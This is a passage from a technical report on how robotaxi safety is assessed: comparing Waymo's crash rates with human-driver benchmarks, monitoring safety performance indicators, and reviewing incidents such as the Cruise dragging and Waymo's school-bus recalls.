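In their comments to NHTSA in February 2026, Consumer Reports and the Alliance both objected that the draft did not explain how to measure a competent and careful driver. Consumer Reports asked for enforceable standards and an independent assessment of each safety case, by NHTSA or outside experts, because otherwise the case could become an "unreviewed self-attestation". The Alliance supported adopting the GTR but opposed government review before deployment in the United States. It preferred audits of documents and enforcement once vehicles are on the road.

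The Alliance's position is somewhat inconsistent. It criticises the careful-driver standard as impossible to quantify, then recommends relying in the meantime on the absence of unreasonable risk, which is no easier to measure. It also asks for clear scenario benchmarks, but wants its members to be free to use their existing methods. Manufacturers have an interest in rules that are definite enough to protect them in court but flexible enough that they don't have to do new work.

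Its strongest practical argument is that no government yet has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth the draft expects. If that is true, an approval could give the public false confidence. But a shortage of assessors is also a reason to train more or approve fewer vehicles at first, and the shortage doesn't make a manufacturer's judgement of its own product more independent.

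A numerical limit on deaths would be hard to verify before deployment. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a robotaxi met the EU's example figure, a developer would need about 30 million hours of driving without a death, or 750 million miles at 25 mph.

Regulators could set minimum standards for things developers can measure sooner, such as collision rates in specified conflicts, detection distances in rain or the time remote staff take to answer. The Alliance itself recommends developing scenario-based measures and acceptance criteria. These standards would let even an inexperienced assessor identify a clearly inadequate system, though the safety case would still have to cover everything outside the tests. The values would be hard to choose. In 2025 NHTSA wrote that the data, methods and metrics for ADS performance standards did "not yet exist", and the companies with the most relevant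 data have published few of their own pass marks.

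## Comparing the deployed fleet with human drivers

Once a fleet has driven millions of miles with nobody behind the wheel, analysts can measure its crash rate instead of predicting it. Comparing that rate with the rate for human drivers requires only each group's crash count and mileage, but making those figures comparable is difficult. Teoh and colleagues, of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers from 2021 to 2024 and published enough of their counts for readers to follow each step.

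### Counting crashes of the same severity

Until June 2025, companies had to report almost any contact involving an ADS vehicle to NHTSA. Waymo estimates that in 41 per cent of its reported collisions, each vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph. Few people would call the police about such a minor collision.

Teoh and colleagues started with 1,692 federal records, which covered 977 incidents because companies often filed several reports on one crash. They removed 239 incidents in which the automation was off, the vehicle was not on a public road, or there was no real crash, such as when a parking barrier came down on a car. They also removed two without a usable description. For the remaining 736, they judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police. They answered "yes" for 80 and "maybe" for 79, and 64 of those 159 involved a driverless Waymo.

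The choice of threshold can reverse the result. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles.

| Driverless Waymo incidents counted | Number | Per million miles | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in the final sample | 372 | 7.4 | 84% higher |
| "Yes" or "maybe" | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| "Yes" only | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |

Teoh and colleagues used the middle row, the more cautious of the two defensible choices, but they relied on the companies' own descriptions. Jang, who had a language model apply a similar test, found that these descriptions often leave out facts recorded elsewhere in the same report. The model classified 26.8 per cent of incidents as possibly reportable, compared with 21.6 per cent for the IIHS researchers. If Waymo's 64 crashes rose in the same proportion, to 79, its rate would still be 61 per cent below the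 human rate.

Analysts also have to use the same unit for the fleet and for human drivers. In 2022, US police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A fleet's crash rate is based on its own crashed vehicles, so the right benchmark is 3.3. Using 1.9 would make the fleet look almost 1.8 times as dangerous, relative to human drivers, as it is. Scanlon and colleagues found mismatched units in several published studies, including *Driving to Safety*, which counted deaths instead of vehicles involved in fatal crashes.

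Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police databases do not list untouched vehicles either. This treats both sides equally but misses some harm. If a robotaxi stops abruptly and two cars behind it collide without hitting it, the comparison does not count that crash against the robotaxi.

### Counting miles on the same roads

NHTSA requires companies to report crashes but not miles driven, so Teoh and colleagues could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, which publishes its driverless mileage. Waymo drove 49.96 million miles in the study period. If it had overstated that distance by 10 per cent, its calculated crash rate would be 9 per cent too low.

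The human crash rate is based on police-reported crashes and federal mileage estimates for the urban areas around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. Motorways were excluded from both because Waymo's driverless cars did not use them at the time. That left 900,509 crashed vehicles in about 222 billion miles.

The human crash rate also depends on an estimate of mileage. In Phoenix, the number of human crashes hardly changed between 2023 and 2024, but the official mileage fell by 18 per cent, so the crash rate rose by 22 per cent. Teoh and colleagues suspect that the drop in mileage came from a data error or a change in how the state reports it, and found that the drop did not affect their conclusions.

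### Correcting for unreported human crashes

NHTSA estimates that human drivers do not report 32 per cent of injury crashes to the police. Waymo therefore divides the police-reported human injury rate by 0.68, which raises it by 47 per cent. Teoh and colleagues instead left the human rate uncorrected and counted only the Waymo crashes they judged a person would have reported.

The correction for underreporting is a national average, and reporting rates probably vary by city. Without the correction, Waymo's latest reduction in injury crashes would be 74 per cent instead of 82.

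For minor crashes, the correction for underreporting is much larger and less certain. Waymo gives two figures for the share of property-damage crashes that go unreported, 60 and 69.7 per cent, and attributes both to NHTSA. Correcting for them would multiply the human crash rate by 2.5 or 3.3. This is a good reason to concentrate on injuries and airbag deployments. Waymo does not correct the human rates for airbag or serious-injury crashes, which probably favours human drivers slightly.

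### Calculating the rate ratio

The rate ratio is the fleet's crash rate divided by the human rate. With miles in millions, the IIHS figures give:

(64 ÷ 49.96) ÷ (900,509 ÷ 221,992) = 1.28 ÷ 4.06 = 0.32

The usual approximation for a 95 per cent interval is:

0.32 × exp(±1.96 × √(1/64 + 1/900,509)) = 0.25 to 0.40

Waymo's crash rate was therefore 68 per cent lower than the human rate, with an interval from 60 to 75 per cent. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from having only 64 Waymo crashes, so more human data would hardly narrow the interval. The interval accounts only for chance, not for a badly chosen benchmark or errors in judging which crashes to count.

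The human rate of 4.06 also gives Los Angeles too much weight, because the city accounts for 41 per cent of the human miles but only 10 per cent of Waymo's. The table corrects for this by multiplying Waymo's miles in each city by the human rate there.

| City | Waymo miles (millions) | Human crash rate per million miles | Crashes expected at the human rate | Waymo's crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
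| Phoenix | 28.2 | 4.63 | 131 | 31 |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 2.40 | 38 | 25 |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 4.01 | 21 | 6 |
| Austin | 0.6 | 3.48 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 50.0 | | 192 | 64 |

Waymo had 64 crashes where human drivers would have had 192, a reduction of 67 per cent. The results differ a lot between cities. In San Francisco the reduction is 35 per cent, with an interval from 4 to 56 per cent. Austin had only two crashes, so its data are compatible with anything from a rate 87 per cent lower than that of human drivers to one 3.7 times as high.

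San Francisco's crash rate for human drivers may be too low. Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, note that California requires police to send the state reports of injury crashes only, and some agencies send few or no reports of other crashes. Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) also raises inconsistent reporting as a possible explanation. For injury crashes alone, Waymo's rate in San Francisco was 76 per cent lower than the human rate, though Waymo had only five such crashes there.

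### How the benchmark moves the answer

Crash risk also varies within a city. Chen and colleagues, who all work for Waymo, divide each county into cells of about 1.3 square kilometres and weight the human crash rate in each cell by the fleet's miles there:

benchmark = Σ (*m*ₛ × *λ*ₛ) ÷ Σ *m*ₛ

Here *m*ₛ is the fleet's mileage in cell *s* and *λ*ₛ is the human crash rate in that cell. The result is the crash rate human drivers would have if they drove where the fleet drives.

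Suppose human drivers crash twice per million miles in a county's suburbs and six times in its centre. They do three-quarters of their driving in the suburbs, so the county average is 3 crashes per million miles. A new fleet does 90 per cent of its driving in the suburbs and crashes 2.4 times per million miles. People driving the same routes would also crash 2.4 times, so the fleet is no safer than they are, although its rate is 20 per cent below the county average. Later, the fleet does half its driving in the centre and still crashes 2.4 times per million miles. The right benchmark is now 4, so the fleet is 40 per cent safer than human drivers, but an analyst who used the county average would still report 20 per cent.

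Chen and colleagues found this pattern in the San Francisco expansion described earlier, when the human crash risk on the fleet's routes rose from below the county average to over 30 per cent above it. For Waymo's 21.9 million driverless miles up to June 2024, the adjustment raised the San Francisco benchmark by 10 to 47 per cent, depending on crash severity. It raised the benchmark for the county around Phoenix by 12 to 20 per cent, and its effect in Los Angeles ranged from a 7 per cent cut to a 34 per cent increase.

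A separate adjustment for time of day, based on 2016 mileage data, changed the San Francisco benchmark by −2 to +16 per cent. The other counties had no suitable data.

Waymo's staff devised these adjustments, which mostly favor Waymo. The reasoning is still sound, since taxis go where people are. Waymo also publishes its miles by cell, so other researchers can repeat the calculation.

The choice of human benchmark makes a large difference. Waymo's current benchmark for injury crashes in San Francisco is 6.71 per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues' figure is 1.27. Waymo's correction for under-reporting accounts for a factor of 1.47 in this gap, and the adjustment for location accounts for up to about a similar factor. Much of the rest probably comes from the area covered, since Teoh and colleagues included Oakland and other surrounding places.

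Waymo's rate there is 0.67, which is 90 per cent below its own benchmark but only 47 per cent below the IIHS one. The IIHS comparison is unfair to Waymo because the 0.67 includes minor injuries that human drivers might not have reported. Waymo's rate is lower either way, but the 90 per cent figure depends heavily on how Waymo built its benchmark.

### The main results

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a study by Waymo staff, compares crash rates over 56.7 million driverless miles with those of human drivers. It uses Waymo's mileage and federal crash reports, along with police and mileage data for human drivers. Waymo had 85 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes and 96 per cent fewer crashes at intersections than human drivers, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. At Waymo's current human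 benchmark of 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles, human drivers would have had about 12 over the same distance, so an 85 per cent reduction means about two for Waymo.

Waymo's newest release uses the same methods and covers 271.3 million miles up to June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re counted third-party liability claims, which people make when they hold the driver of the other vehicle responsible. In their first study, which covered 3.8 million miles, Waymo had 76 per cent fewer property-damage claims than human drivers and no injury claims. Their second study covered 25.3 million miles. Claims do not depend on whether anyone called the police, but they can take years to arrive. They also reflect responsibility for crashes more than involvement in them, so a robotaxi that other drivers often rear-end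 could have a good claims record.

The benchmark used in the claims studies also has weaknesses. It groups human drivers by home postcode rather than crash location, and according to Chen and colleagues, it does not separate motorways from other roads.

| Source | Driverless miles | Outcome | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues | 56.7 million | Serious-injury crashes | 85% | about 39–98% |
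| Waymo | 271.3 million | Serious-injury crashes | 95% | 85–99% |
| | | All injury crashes | 82% | 79–85% |
| | | Crashes with an airbag deployment | 82% | 77–85% |
| Teoh and colleagues | 50.0 million | Police-reportable crashes | 68% | 60–75% |
| | | Nonfatal injury crashes | 81% | 68–89% |
| Swiss Re and Waymo | 25.3 million | Property-damage claims | 88% | Significant |
| | | Injury claims | 92% | Significant |

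The intervals in the first four rows are rough calculations from the number of crashes and treat the human benchmark as exact.

These results agree well, but they are not independent. They all use Waymo's mileage, and all except the claims studies use crash reports that Waymo filed. IIHS independently judged which crashes to count and how often human drivers crash, the two steps where a biased analyst would have the most freedom.

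The improvement is smallest in rear-end crashes. In Waymo's release, its cars had 88 injury crashes of this type, 48 per cent fewer than the expected 169, whereas they had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with an expected 404. Rear-end crashes make up almost half of all Waymo's injury crashes. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars seldom hit the vehicle in front. Other drivers hit them from behind 40 per cent less often than they hit human-driven cars, but this difference could be due to chance.

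The results for cyclists are a reason for caution about the IIHS totals. Waymo had three reportable crashes with cyclists, a rate 19 per cent above the human one, but the interval runs from 62 per cent lower to 3.7 times as high. Waymo's larger dataset has nine injury crashes with cyclists, compared with 65 expected from its benchmark. The newer figure is much stronger evidence, but the two studies define crashes differently. An independent analysis of the later miles would help establish how Waymo compares with human drivers on crashes with cyclists.

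### Other fleets

Much less is known about other companies. In December 2025, Scanlon and colleagues judged that only one company, their own employer, had published enough data for a rigorous analysis. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, used mileage that companies had reported to California. They had about a million driverless miles for Waymo and three-quarters of a million for Cruise, and found a higher crash rate for Cruise.

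Comparisons between companies based on federal crash reports can mislead because companies record the operator of a driverless car differently. Waymo enters "none", while Cruise entered a remote operator. Jang found that selecting only reports marked "none" gives 455 Waymo incidents and one from any other company. An analyst who did this could mistake findings about Waymo for findings about driverless cars in general.

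Jang's method estimates mileage from how often other drivers hit the ADS vehicle, so it can include companies that do not publish their mileage. Without Waymo, the remaining fleets still rarely hit the car in front, but the sample is small, and Scanlon and colleagues doubt that the method suits automated driving.

### Deaths, empty cars and changing software

Even 271 million miles provide limited evidence about deaths. Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo would have been in about one fatal crash over the IIHS study period, so having none shows little. Over 271 million miles, it would have been in about six. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its rate was lower, Waymo could have been in at most one. A fleet that was 80 per cent safer than human drivers would have a 66 per cent chance of having one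 or none. Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately and says it has too few miles for a significant result.

Waymo's figure of 95 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes is based on only three crashes, where human drivers would have had 58. Waymo confirms each case from the police report and marks it "unknown" if it cannot get the report in time. Three more confirmed cases would lower the reduction to 90 per cent.

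Robotaxis often drive with nobody inside, so there are fewer people to injure in a crash. In the IIHS data, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars were empty. Jang calculates that empty cars explain about 42 per cent of the difference between ADS and human drivers in the share of crashes that injure someone. Waymo answers that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that its crashes with an airbag deployment fell by as much as its injury crashes. This is a good reason to doubt that empty cars account for the whole effect.

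Robotaxis also add traffic when they drive empty, so crash rates per mile cannot show whether they reduce the total number of injury crashes. At Waymo's current injury rate, a robotaxi that replaces a human-driven trip could drive 5.6 times as far before causing as many injury crashes as the human driver. If the passenger would otherwise have walked or shared a bus, the robotaxi may add to the total from the first mile.

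Waymo's total also combines many versions of its software, which can hide changes in the crash rate, for better or worse. Its cars drove about 100 million of the 271 million miles in the first half of 2026. Suppose they had 0.6 injury crashes per million miles until the end of 2025 and 0.8 afterwards. The combined rate would be 0.67, the figure Waymo reports, even though the rate had risen by a third.

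Scanlon and colleagues describe several ways to divide the miles. Analysing one software version is most relevant, but that version may be replaced before it has driven enough miles. A rolling window, such as the latest 50 million miles, shows recent performance with a fixed amount of data. Researchers should choose the window before they look at the results so that they can't pick one that favours their conclusion.

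### Average, sober or in a new car

All the crash-rate results above use the average human driver as their benchmark, which Streetsblog USA called "way too low" in a headline. Teoh and colleagues also say that doing better than that driver does not make a fleet safe.

A benchmark for sober, attentive drivers is hard to build because nobody records how many miles people drive in that condition. Scanlon and colleagues cite an attempt by Goodall, who used recordings of everyday driving to estimate how much less often a "sober, rested, attentive, and cautious" driver crashes. To match Waymo in the IIHS study, such a driver would need a crash rate less than a third of the average. Excluding deaths from alcohol-impaired driving lowers the US road death rate by only 31 per cent. That figure concerns deaths, but it suggests that drunk drivers alone do not explain Waymo's advantage.

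The second claims study also compared Waymo with human drivers in cars from model years 2018 to 2021, many of which have automatic emergency braking. Waymo had 86 per cent fewer property-damage claims and 90 per cent fewer injury claims than these drivers, compared with 88 and 92 per cent fewer than human drivers overall. These figures imply that the newer cars had 14 per cent fewer property-damage claims and 20 per cent fewer injury claims than the average car. Koopman and Widen's "risk subsidy" is therefore real, but far too small to explain Waymo's advantage. It could explain the whole advantage of a fleet that was only 10 or 15 per cent better than average.

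### The RAVE checklist and independent access

In 2025, researchers from universities, developers, insurers and research institutes published RAVE (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation), a checklist for studies that compare automated vehicles with human drivers. It covers a study's quality, transparency and interpretation of results. Its central requirements are that the data for the two groups match in crash severity, driving conditions and units.

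The checklist also recommends reporting crashes per mile instead of miles per crash. Suppose one fleet averages a million miles per crash where human drivers average 750,000, and another averages 500,000 where human drivers average 250,000. Both fleets travel 250,000 more miles per crash than human drivers, but the first fleet's crash rate is 25 per cent lower than the human rate, while the second's is 50 per cent lower.

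Kusano and colleagues assessed their own study against the RAVE checklist. This can help readers find the study's weak points, but it doesn't replace an outside check. RAVE's first three authors are Scanlon of Waymo and Teoh and Kidd of IIHS, so the people behind the main Waymo studies helped write the standard for judging them. An ISO standard in preparation could involve a wider group.

Both teams want better public data. Teoh and colleagues ask NHTSA to require monthly mileage by location, with driverless and supervised miles listed separately. They also want a single record for each crash and the injury scale that police use. As fleets grow, it will soon be impossible to read every crash description by hand, as they did.

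Scanlon and colleagues want developers to release mileage even if no law requires it. They also recommend publishing benchmarks before the results are in, so that nobody can choose a flattering one afterwards. For data too sensitive to publish, they point to a partnership in which carmakers give driver-assistance data to the MITRE Corporation, an intermediary that protects the carmakers' identities. A similar arrangement could let outsiders verify a robotaxi company's mileage. Neither IIHS nor Swiss Re has reported verifying such mileage.

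### Testing the predictions in the safety case

Waymo uses these comparisons to check whether the methods behind its safety case work, not to establish that its cars are safe enough.

The developer should compare the fleet with the safety case's prediction as well as with human drivers. Suppose a safety case predicts 0.30 airbag crashes per million miles, or 15 in 50 million miles, and the fleet has 27 over that distance. The fleet's rate is still 66 per cent below Waymo's human benchmark of 1.61 per million miles. But if the prediction were right, the chance of at least 27 crashes would be about 0.3 per cent. Something in the simulation, the scenarios or the assumptions about other drivers is probably wrong, and the same error may affect the predictions for rarer and more serious crashes.

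If a developer's predicted crash rates hold up after release, it has better grounds for trusting its methods next time. Waymo has not published the crash rates it predicted before its releases, so outsiders can compare its fleet with human drivers but cannot check whether the fleet performs as Waymo predicted in its safety case.

### Moving to a new city, vehicle or developer

A developer that expands to another city has to decide what it expects to stay the same. Across Waymo's five areas, its injury crash rate ranges from 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles, while the human benchmark varies much more, from 1.95 to 6.71. Waymo's percentage advantage therefore depends heavily on the local benchmark, and ranges from 65 per cent in Los Angeles to 90 per cent in San Francisco.

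Suppose the human benchmark in a sixth city is 2.0 injury crashes per million miles. If the developer assumes the same 82 per cent reduction, it will predict a rate of 0.36. If it assumes the same crash rate as elsewhere, it will predict 0.67, a 66 per cent reduction. Waymo's record so far fits the second assumption better, and that assumption is also the more cautious one here. In Atlanta, which is a small test, Waymo had seven injury crashes in 8.6 million miles, compared with about six expected from its overall rate.

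The developer also has to show that the old data covers every important condition in the new city. Waymo says none of the cities in its comparison has much snow, so its 271 million miles provide almost no evidence about driving in snow. Those miles also cover only surface streets. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps*, by Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, provides human benchmarks for motorways, which will let analysts compare Waymo's motorway driving with that of humans once Waymo has done enough of it.

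Insurers face the same problem when they price coverage for a fleet in a new place. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) addresses this problem. Credibility weighting, a standard actuarial technique, combines local experience with experience from elsewhere and gives the local data more weight as they accumulate. If a fleet has 1.2 injury crashes per million miles in its new city and 0.67 elsewhere, and the local data get a weight of 0.3, the estimate is 0.3 × 1.2 + 0.7 × 0.67 = 0.83 injury crashes per million miles. An insurer can charge extra for the remaining uncertainty, but a developer has to reduce it, for instance by testing on the new streets and starting with a few cars.

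Even with the same software, a new vehicle may have different sensor blind spots, brakes that respond more slowly, or a taller bonnet that injures pedestrians more severely. The developer could argue that the software will still yield at the right moments, but would have to remeasure detection and stopping distances and recalculate the injuries that depend on them.

One developer's results provide very little evidence about another's cars. Waymo and Cruise ran driverless cars in the same city in the same period, and their crash rates differed. Teoh and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to companies other than Waymo. A new developer can use the same human benchmarks and counting rules, but it has to measure its crash rate over miles driven by its own cars.

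## Keeping the case true after deployment

A safety case describes particular vehicles running particular software on particular streets. All of these change once a service is running, so a claim that was true at launch can become false. Loba and colleagues insist that a deployed vehicle should never operate while its safety argument is invalid, which means the developer has to notice when a claim fails and act before someone gets hurt.

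### How a case goes out of date

Software updates are the most frequent reason a safety case goes out of date, because they can alter the behaviour that earlier tests measured. New places and vehicles are the next most frequent. In November 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) let Waymo expand to areas including San Diego and Sacramento and deploy a new vehicle, the Ojai. Waymo then asked the state's Public Utilities Commission, in *Advice Letter 0004*, to approve an updated passenger safety plan. A year later Waymo was operating in 15 cities, according to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026).

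Traffic can also change while the car stays the same. A city may raise a speed limit or remove a left-turn arrow, and other drivers may learn that robotaxis yield and start pulling out in front of them.

Some assumptions are wrong from the start, but nobody finds out until the fleet meets an exception. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports a collision in which a Waymo car was following an officer's directions when something briefly hid the officer from view. In another case, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo's cars could detect a flooded lane on a faster road and slow down, but not stop. According to NHTSA, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps until it had a full remedy, in effect narrowing its safety claim to conditions where it still held.

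### Attaching an indicator to a claim

A safety performance indicator (SPI) is a measured quantity tied to a claim, with a threshold beyond which the claim may no longer be true. A fleet's crash rate becomes an SPI only when someone has decided which claim it tests and what happens if it rises too far.

In the earlier example of an automated truck that must recognise heavy snow, Loba and colleagues suggest tracking how often the truck fails to detect snowfall. They would also track how often its stopping manoeuvres succeed, to test the claim that it then reaches a safe state. If either measure crosses its threshold, engineers look for the root cause. They may conclude that the threshold was a poor guess and recalibrate it, or they may have to restrict the ODD, change the sensors and rewrite part of the argument. If the gap in the argument came from a template, they should correct the template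 too, so that the next project doesn't inherit it.

The easy way to stop an alarm is to recalibrate its threshold. Loba and colleagues expect recalibration mainly in early commercial service, when engineers have little data for setting thresholds, but a company with a busy fleet can always find a reason to call a threshold too strict. Someone outside the team responsible should approve any change, and the alarm itself should not be the reason for it.

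### An alarm for the left turn

The left turn at dusk shows how much data an alarm needs. Suppose the fleet makes 20,000 of these turns a week and waits for an oncoming vehicle in 8,000 of them. The developer reviews its indicators every five weeks. One indicator tests assumption A1, that oncoming vehicles never exceed 45 mph. Because a single speeding driver would disprove that, the developer has restated A1 as a rate.

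| Claim | Indicator | Events expected in five weeks at the limit | Alarm | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G1: at most 1 injury crash per 10 million turns | Injury crashes during the turn | 0.01 | 1 | Stop making the turn at dusk |
| G2.1: cameras overlook at most 1 vehicle in 10,000 waits | Vehicles that only the radar detected | 4 | 9 | Wait for longer gaps and find the cause |
| A1, restated: at most 1 oncoming vehicle in 1,000 exceeds 45 mph | Measured speed of one vehicle per wait | 40 | 55 | Avoid the fastest junctions and recalculate the gap |

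One injury crash in five weeks would be strong evidence against G1, because the chance of any in that time is only 1 per cent at the permitted rate. Five weeks without one would be very weak evidence for G1, because the fleet would still have a 90 per cent chance of that result if the true rate were ten times the limit.

The camera indicator gives earlier warning. The event threshold is nine, rather than the four implied by the limit, because chance alone would often produce six or seven.

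| True rate at which cameras overlook vehicles | Expected events | Chance of at least nine |
|---|---|---|
| At the limit | 4 | 2% |
| Twice the limit | 8 | 41% |
| Three times the limit | 12 | 84% |

The developer would probably miss a doubling in any one review. With ten weeks of data and a threshold of 14, it would detect a doubling 73 per cent of the time, but the developer may have replaced the software by then. The speed indicator records far more events, so with a false-alarm rate also below 2 per cent, it would detect a doubling more than 99 per cent of the time, provided the speeding drivers do not arrive in groups.

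With 100 indicators like the camera indicator, all exactly at their limits, staff would see about two false alarms per review and might start to ignore them. A second, lower threshold that triggers a smaller response helps. Seven or more overlooked vehicles, which would happen by chance in 11 per cent of reviews, could prompt an engineer to watch the recordings, while nine or more would lead to a change in how the cars drive.

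The camera indicator can also miss failures, because it counts only vehicles that the radar detected. If both sensors fail to detect motorcycles, the count stays low even though G2.2, the claim about the radar, is false. To find such cases, staff would have to check a random sample of recordings or look for oncoming drivers who braked hard during the turn.

### Releasing new software

Repeating every test for every release would take too long, so developers reuse some evidence. They justify this with a change-impact argument, which has to show that they have found every claim the change could affect, that the old evidence still holds for the other claims, and that new evidence supports the affected ones.

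Suppose a release changes only how the car predicts the movements of oncoming vehicles. For the left turn, the developer might decide as follows.

| Evidence | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sn1 and Sn2: camera and radar results | Reuse | The sensors and detection software are the same |
| Sn3: simulated outcomes when both sensors overlook a vehicle | Reuse | The car cannot predict the path of a vehicle it has not detected |
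| Sn4: 150 million simulated turns | Repeat | The predictions determine which gaps the car accepts |
| Sn5: fault analysis of motor, brakes and steering | Reuse | The hardware is the same |
| Sn5: 200 turns on a test track | Repeat in part | A changed prediction could make the car hesitate in the oncoming lane |

Finding every affected claim is the hardest part. Engineers can trace which functions use the predictions, then run the old and new software on the same driving logs and explain every difference in behaviour. But the logs must contain enough of the situations in which a new fault could appear. If a fault appears in one of every 100 encounters of some kind, 20 recorded encounters have an 18 per cent chance of revealing it, and about 300 have a 95 per cent chance.

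Comparing each release only with the one before it can hide a slow decline in safety. If a developer tolerates a 2 per cent increase in risk per release, the risk will be 49 per cent higher after 20 such increases. The developer should therefore also compare each release with a fixed baseline, and periodically regenerate the evidence carried forward from earlier releases.

### The Cruise crash

Neither Cruise nor Waymo has published a completed safety case, so outsiders have to infer from public records which claims failed in their best-known incidents.

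In the crash described earlier, in San Francisco on 2 October 2023, the Cruise robotaxi hit the pedestrian, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet. In its recall filing that November, Cruise said the software had wrongly classified the impact as a side collision, so the car pulled out of traffic instead of staying where it was.

Clearing the lane is often sensible, because a stationary car can cause a second crash. The failed claim was that the car would move after a collision only when it was safe to do so. Counting similar events could not have given Cruise much warning. The company estimated that an event with a similar risk of serious injury might recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its fleet had driven about 5 million driverless miles, so on that estimate the chance of seeing even one was between 5 and 39 per cent. A more useful indicator would have been how often the software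 misclassified impacts of any severity, because even minor collisions test the same function. The recall filing does not mention such an indicator. Cruise changed the software in 950 vehicles so that they would remain stationary after a similar collision.

Cruise also failed to mention the dragging in its early crash reports to NHTSA. Under a 2024 consent order, it paid a $1.5 million penalty and had to submit a plan to improve its reporting. It also paid $500,000 to resolve a criminal case over a false report.

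That was a failure of the process argument, which depends on staff giving regulators a full account. A regulator who reads only that the car hit someone whom another driver had thrown into its path has little reason to ask what the car did next. A developer could monitor this claim by having people outside the incident team compare its crash reports with the video, and a single serious omission should be enough to raise an alarm.

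### Stopped school buses

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo robotaxi in Atlanta stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing, then drove around it while students were getting off. NHTSA learned of this from the media and opened an investigation on 17 October. The agency judged in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) that similar incidents had probably happened before, since the fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

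Waymo gave its explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software had long included features to keep its cars from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated a Waymo car waiting for a school bus as an obstruction, and the car drove on.

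The failed claim was that the car stays stopped until the bus turns off its lights and retracts its stop arm. This example also shows how a change-impact argument can fail. Nobody had changed the rule about school buses or the feature for priority vehicles, but a change to prediction made the feature override the rule. Engineers who checked only the claims about prediction would have missed this effect.

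Waymo had monitoring that covered the behaviour. It identified an event from 22 September, and engineers found the cause in October while analysing a rise in the number of cars passing buses. This is roughly how an SPI should work, though the filing gives no threshold. On 30 October, Waymo's Field Safety Committee approved a fix outside the normal release schedule. Every affected car had it by 17 November, about two months after the faulty release came into wide use in mid-September. Waymo linked 12 police citations but no collisions to the fault.

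Before deciding on a recall on 2 December, Waymo's Safety Board also considered how often human drivers illegally pass school buses. That comparison is relevant to a positive risk balance, but it cannot support a claim that the car obeys the law. It may also set a very low standard. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US accident investigator, describes an incident in which five other vehicles passed the same bus.

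Topka, who heads NHTSA's defects office, wrote to Waymo about 19 violations that the Austin school district had documented. Five of them happened after Waymo had assured the district that it had updated the software, according to The Robot Report.

In the NTSB incident, on the morning of 12 January 2026, the robotaxi was the first vehicle to stop for the school bus, but it moved off after a remote assistant wrongly answered no when asked whether the bus's signals were active. The recall remedy may have worked as intended. The sub-claim that failed was that remote staff identify bus signals correctly. A developer that monitored only the repaired fault would have recorded a success. The main indicator therefore has to measure the higher claim, by counting every stopped school bus that a car passes illegally, whatever the cause.

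On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had been adequate. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents happened after the remedy. Waymo responded that it had received no school bus citation since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*, 2026). The lack of citations is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and police do not cite every violation. The number of school buses the cars encountered would be more informative. If a fault had caused a violation in one of every 500 encounters, Waymo would need about 1,500 encounters without a violation to be 95 per cent confident that the rate had fallen.

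### Motorway construction zones

A 2026 case tested whether a developer could contain a problem once it had found one. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), also written by Waymo, gives the sequence:

- On 11 April, a robotaxi in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a planned motorway construction zone. Five more did so on 19 April.
- On 20 April, the Field Safety Committee began reviewing these events. It restricted motorway driving until staff had improved how the service responded to closures.
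- On 18 May, seven robotaxis in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted motorway driving again.
- On 8 June, the Safety Board decided on a recall, which covered 3,871 vehicles. Waymo began installing new software on 16 June and returned to motorways on 25 June.

The claim that the cars stay out of closed lanes failed, and the filing does not mention an indicator for it. With workers in the road, a sensible threshold would be one incursion. An immediate response to the event of 11 April might have prevented the five events eight days later.

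The 13 cars also provide less evidence than 13 independent events would, because they entered closures on only three days. This clustering is a reason for fleet operators to keep every other car away from a closure as soon as one has driven into it.

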